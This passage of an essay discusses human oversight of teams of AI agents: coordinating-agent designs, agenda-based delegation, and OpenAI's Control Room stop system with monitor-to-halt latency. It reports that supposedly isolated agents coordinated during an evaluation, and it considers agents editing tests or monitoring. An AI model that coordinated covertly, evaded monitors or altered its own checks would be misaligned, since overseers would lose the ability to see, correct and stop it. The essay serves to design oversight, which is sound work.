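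Most of the developers' shortcuts point to the opposite failure. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the results, or trusted the agent because they did not know the subject themselves. One developer was out of the loop because the agent had written the code, and spent quite a while on a change as small as a font size.

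The study also provides no test of the cascade between neighbouring agents. The developers mostly described giving fairly small tasks to one agent, or to several in sequence. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is why they saw so little live monitoring. The interviews date from July and August 2025, so they may be a poor guide to teams of agents that work unattended for a day. To find out whether oversight turns into super-control, researchers would need command logs from the same people over several months, ideally as they moved from one agent to many.

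### A coordinating agent between the human and the team

Nobody can read everything that a large team produces. Jieyu Zhou of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed *OrchVis* so that a coordinating agent reads it and gives the human a summary. The design separates goals from tasks. Having a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400 is a goal, while searching for flights is a task that may achieve it. Planning a trip would go like this:

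1. The user describes the trip, and the coordinating agent turns the description into goals for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary.
2. The user corrects the goals before any work starts.
3. The coordinating agent assigns the tasks by comparing what each one requires with the other agents' tools and past performance.
4. A checking program tests the results against conditions attached to each goal. The screen shows progress towards goals and hides the tasks unless the user wants to see them.
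5. If two results clash, such as the outbound flight and a show that evening, the system pauses only the affected branches. It suggests repairs and predicts the progress, risk and cost of each. The user picks one or asks for others.

The checking program reports whether the plan achieves each goal, and also calculates a score:

score = share of hard conditions met + λ × share of soft conditions met

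Hard conditions are requirements, soft conditions are preferences, and λ (lambda) sets how much the preferences count. A plan that breaks a hard condition can score higher than one that meets them all. Suppose a goal has four hard conditions and two soft ones, and λ is 0.5. A plan that meets all the hard conditions and neither soft one scores 1. A plan that breaks one hard condition but meets both soft ones scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. The user should therefore check first whether the plan achieves the goal. With four hard conditions, the designer could also avoid the problem by keeping λ below 0.25.

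Zhou has not tested the design with users or on benchmarks, but plans to do both. The paper cites a study by Clarke and colleagues in which users preferred working through a coordinating agent to dealing with several agents directly. But this preference does not show that users notice more mistakes this way, and a good summary could make them notice fewer.

A more basic objection is that the design moves central control into a machine. The coordinating agent makes the decisions that would otherwise overload a human super-controller and, like a human in that role, it is a single point of failure. It doesn't get tired, but if it misinterprets a goal, it misdirects every agent at once. The checking program may not catch the error, because its conditions come from the same interpretation of the user's request. If the coordinating agent treats arriving before the show as a preference rather than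 a requirement, the checking program will too. The user's only protection is to spot the error in step 2.

The objection matters less for a trip, where nobody expected the agents to organise themselves. In a team that does organise itself, a designer could keep an agent that reports to the human but give it no power to assign work. It would read what the other agents publish and tell the human about progress and conflicts. The human would still depend on its choice of what to report, and should regularly check some of the original records. If 5% of the agents' actions have a problem that the summaries leave out, a random check of 30 actions has a 79% chance of including at least one action with an omitted problem.

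### The demand for real human authority

Many lawyers, philosophers and governments worry more about people who are in charge only on paper than about overloaded supervisors. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, review the idea of meaningful human control, which they take to mean that people can understand how a system makes decisions, can intervene effectively when it goes wrong, and are accountable for the result. They acknowledge that the term still has no generally accepted definition. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it became a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons the following year. It has since spread to fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

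Liu and Xu propose dividing decisions by risk. AI can decide alone on routine matters such as data entry. For moderate risks, such as content moderation, it can propose decisions under human supervision. For high risks, such as surgery or weapons, it should only support a human who decides. The human's decisions must also change what the system does. If a doctor rejects a diagnosis, the system must offer a way to change it and then act on the change.

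This scheme could prevent a lot of harm, and it need not create super-controllers if the list of high-risk decisions is short. But it rates decisions by type, and a team of agents can cause serious harm through a long series of individually low-risk actions. If the designer responds by moving more actions into the higher-risk categories, a human will soon be approving everything.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem, using the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she gains little from the secretary, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she finds out about harm too late. For example, the secretary might turn down each student's meeting request because her calendar is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but after a month she has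 met no students.

Baum and colleagues explain failures of this kind with a condition that philosophers call tracking. A system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change the system's behaviour. A self-driving car might respond perfectly to every pedestrian and junction but fail to track the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The AI secretary in the example tracks the state of the calendar, but not its user's commitment to her students.

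The proposed solution is for the human overseer to write an agenda before the agent starts. The agenda sets out rules, limits and values, and says when the agent must refer a matter to her. The agent works freely within it. Afterwards, she inspects the records, including the agent's reasons for its choices, and improves the agenda for next time.

Managers have long delegated to people by setting goals beforehand and judging results afterwards. Baum and colleagues point out that this relies on knowledge that staff pick up through training and conversation. A manager can ask an employee whether they understand why something matters, but an AI agent may give a good answer without changing its behaviour. The agenda therefore has to spell out much that an experienced employee would already know.

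Baum and colleagues hold that the human must answer for what the agent does even if she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This prevents her from blaming the agent and gives her a strong reason to inspect its records, though it might seem harsh when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Baum and colleagues also discuss the risk that an agenda creates an illusion of control.

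### How limits set in advance can serve both aims

An agenda gives people authority over what matters to them without making them decide for each agent. Suppose the secretary handles 40 messages an hour and a human needs a minute to check each one. Approving them all would take 40 minutes an hour. If the agenda requires the secretary to refer only one message in twenty, the human spends two minutes an hour on referrals, plus whatever time she sets aside for inspecting the records. Inspecting them also keeps her familiar with the agent's normal behaviour, so she is less likely to be out of the loop when something goes wrong.

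The argument is philosophical, and the interviews with developers suggest two practical difficulties. People often do not know how much detail an agent needs, so an agenda will have gaps, and agents do not always follow written instructions. Wherever possible, designers should therefore set important limits through permissions, which other software enforces, rather than instructions, which the agent may misunderstand. For example, if an agent's account cannot delete customer records, that limit holds even if the agent never reads an instruction not to delete them.

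Some limits also have to apply to totals. For example, the head of the research group could require the agent to refer the matter to her once it has refused three students in a week. A limit on single actions would never be triggered, since each refusal is acceptable by itself.

### A stop that does not depend on the agents

Setting limits in advance isn't enough if agents find a way around them. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated with one another during an evaluation in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their investigation.

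OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's approach to such risks in research, internal use and public release. The limit on internet access is set in advance. Models in training have no connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

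For stopping jobs, the company uses a central system that it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It keeps track of every research job that uses a model and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alarm or pauses the job itself.
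2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software "fails closed", meaning it refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until the service is back. According to 凤凰网, the arrangement covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

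The 35 seconds start when someone, or the monitoring system, decides to stop the job. If 20 agents each take an action every five seconds, they take up to 140 more actions after that decision. If the monitor also needs a minute to notice a problem and a person needs four minutes to read the alarm and decide, the total rises to 1,340. If the monitor stops the job without waiting for a person, the total is 380. An alarm can also fail to lead to a stop. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert that did not lead to the expected halt as one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures. A designer should therefore test the whole chain from alarm to halt, including whether anyone uses the switch.

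A program that an agent has already launched may keep running after the overseer refuses further output, so the designer also needs a way to end running programs and withdraw access rights.

### Why stopping differs from steering

When a supervisor steers one agent in a team of 20, the other 19 may react to the change, but stopping all 20 at once leaves none to react. In the load model, *k*, the number of new exceptions that each intervention causes, is then zero until the restart. Stopping 2,000 agents takes the same effort as stopping 20, and the supervisor does not need to know which agent is at fault. A stop halts all useful work and does not solve the problem, but it gives people time to look for the cause.

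Stopping only the suspicious agent disrupts less work, and sometimes it is enough. But a self-organising team works around a missing member. If the stopped agent was carrying out a harmful task from a shared list, another agent may soon pick the task up, so the supervisor would have to lock the task too. When it is unclear how far a problem has spread, stopping everything is safer.

The designer also has to decide what an agent should do when told to stop. A coding agent can usually just freeze, although freezing halfway through changing a database may leave the database unusable. A drone in the air has to land first. Failing closed suits research, where a false alarm mainly wastes time, but a hospital that relies on its agents would need people ready to take over if they stopped.

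A person with the power to stop the agents makes only one decision for them, whether they continue, and so is not a super-controller. The case for centralised swarm control is an argument for centralising decisions about the mission as well.

A collaborating role is enough as long as the agents give proper weight to what people tell them and truthfully report what they are doing. Changing a goal or an incentive has no reliable effect on agents that pursue something else, and a shared display is misleading if agents coordinate where nobody can see them. Collaboration is also too slow when harm will occur before the agents can adjust, or when nobody can reverse it. A supervisor who knows that something is badly wrong, but not what, cannot steer the agents. In all these cases, people need the authority to stop the system without the agents' consent.

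### An allocation for 20 coding agents

Suppose 20 agents maintain an online shop's software. They choose tasks from a shared list and post on a shared board which files they are about to change. One supervisor, with a deputy, oversees them. The numbers below are invented and would need testing.

| Matter | Who decides | Limit or default |
|---|---|---|
| Which task to take, how to write the code, who changes a shared file first | The agents | If two agents cannot agree after three messages, the existing code stays and both take other tasks |
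| Whether to accept a routine change | A second agent, once the tests pass | Fixes may touch only the faulty part; the supervisor checks a random sample |
| Unclear requirements, new outside libraries, changes that affect more than three other agents | The supervisor, when an agent asks | The agent works on something else while it waits; no answer means no |
| Changes to payments, logins or personal data, and every release to customers | The supervisor, each time | The deputy decides if the supervisor is away |
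| Tests that the code must pass | The supervisor; agents may propose changes | No agent can edit a test for its own code |
| Deleting customer data, using unapproved network connections, or changing permissions, logs, monitoring or the stop control | Forbidden to all agents | Permissions block the action |

The team also limits how long a repair can wait, because each agent may have good reasons to leave a difficult one to somebody else. Any repair that has been on the list for five days goes to the supervisor.

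The list of matters that agents ask their supervisor about has to be short. Suppose each question takes the supervisor four minutes, and every five answers lead to one new question on average. If every agent asks an original question once every two hours, the supervisor spends 83% of the day answering and agents wait 20 minutes for an answer. If they ask once every four hours, the supervisor spends 42% of the day answering, or 200 minutes out of eight hours, and the wait falls to about three minutes.

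Reviewing needs the same discipline. If each agent finishes three changes a day and a review takes ten minutes, reviewing all 60 changes would take ten hours. Suppose six of them affect payments, logins or personal data. The supervisor reviews those six and nine of the other 54, chosen at random, which takes two and a half hours. After these reviews and the questions, the supervisor has a little over two hours a day for planning and reading the agents' records.

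If three of those 54 changes contain a serious fault that the second agent missed, the day's sample has a 43% chance of including at least one of them. If this happens every day, the chance over a five-day week is 94%. Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring problem, but it will often miss a single bad change. Any part of the software where one bad change could do serious damage belongs on the list that the supervisor always reviews.

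Anyone on the shop's technical staff can stop all 20 agents without giving a reason first. The monitoring software also stops them all if an agent tries to change permissions, logs, monitoring or the stop control. If an agent tries to use an unapproved network connection, the software stops only that agent and locks its task, because this is more likely to be an ordinary mistake. Agents can pause themselves and report one another, but they cannot stop the team, because a single faulty agent could then keep everyone from working. The stop ends running programs, withdraws access rights and blocks further output. The staff practise it every month.

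Only the supervisor or the deputy can restart the team. They first find out what caused the stop, repair or remove half-finished changes, and check which tasks should stay locked. Then they start five agents and add the others gradually, because 20 agents reading the same list at once could all choose the same tasks.
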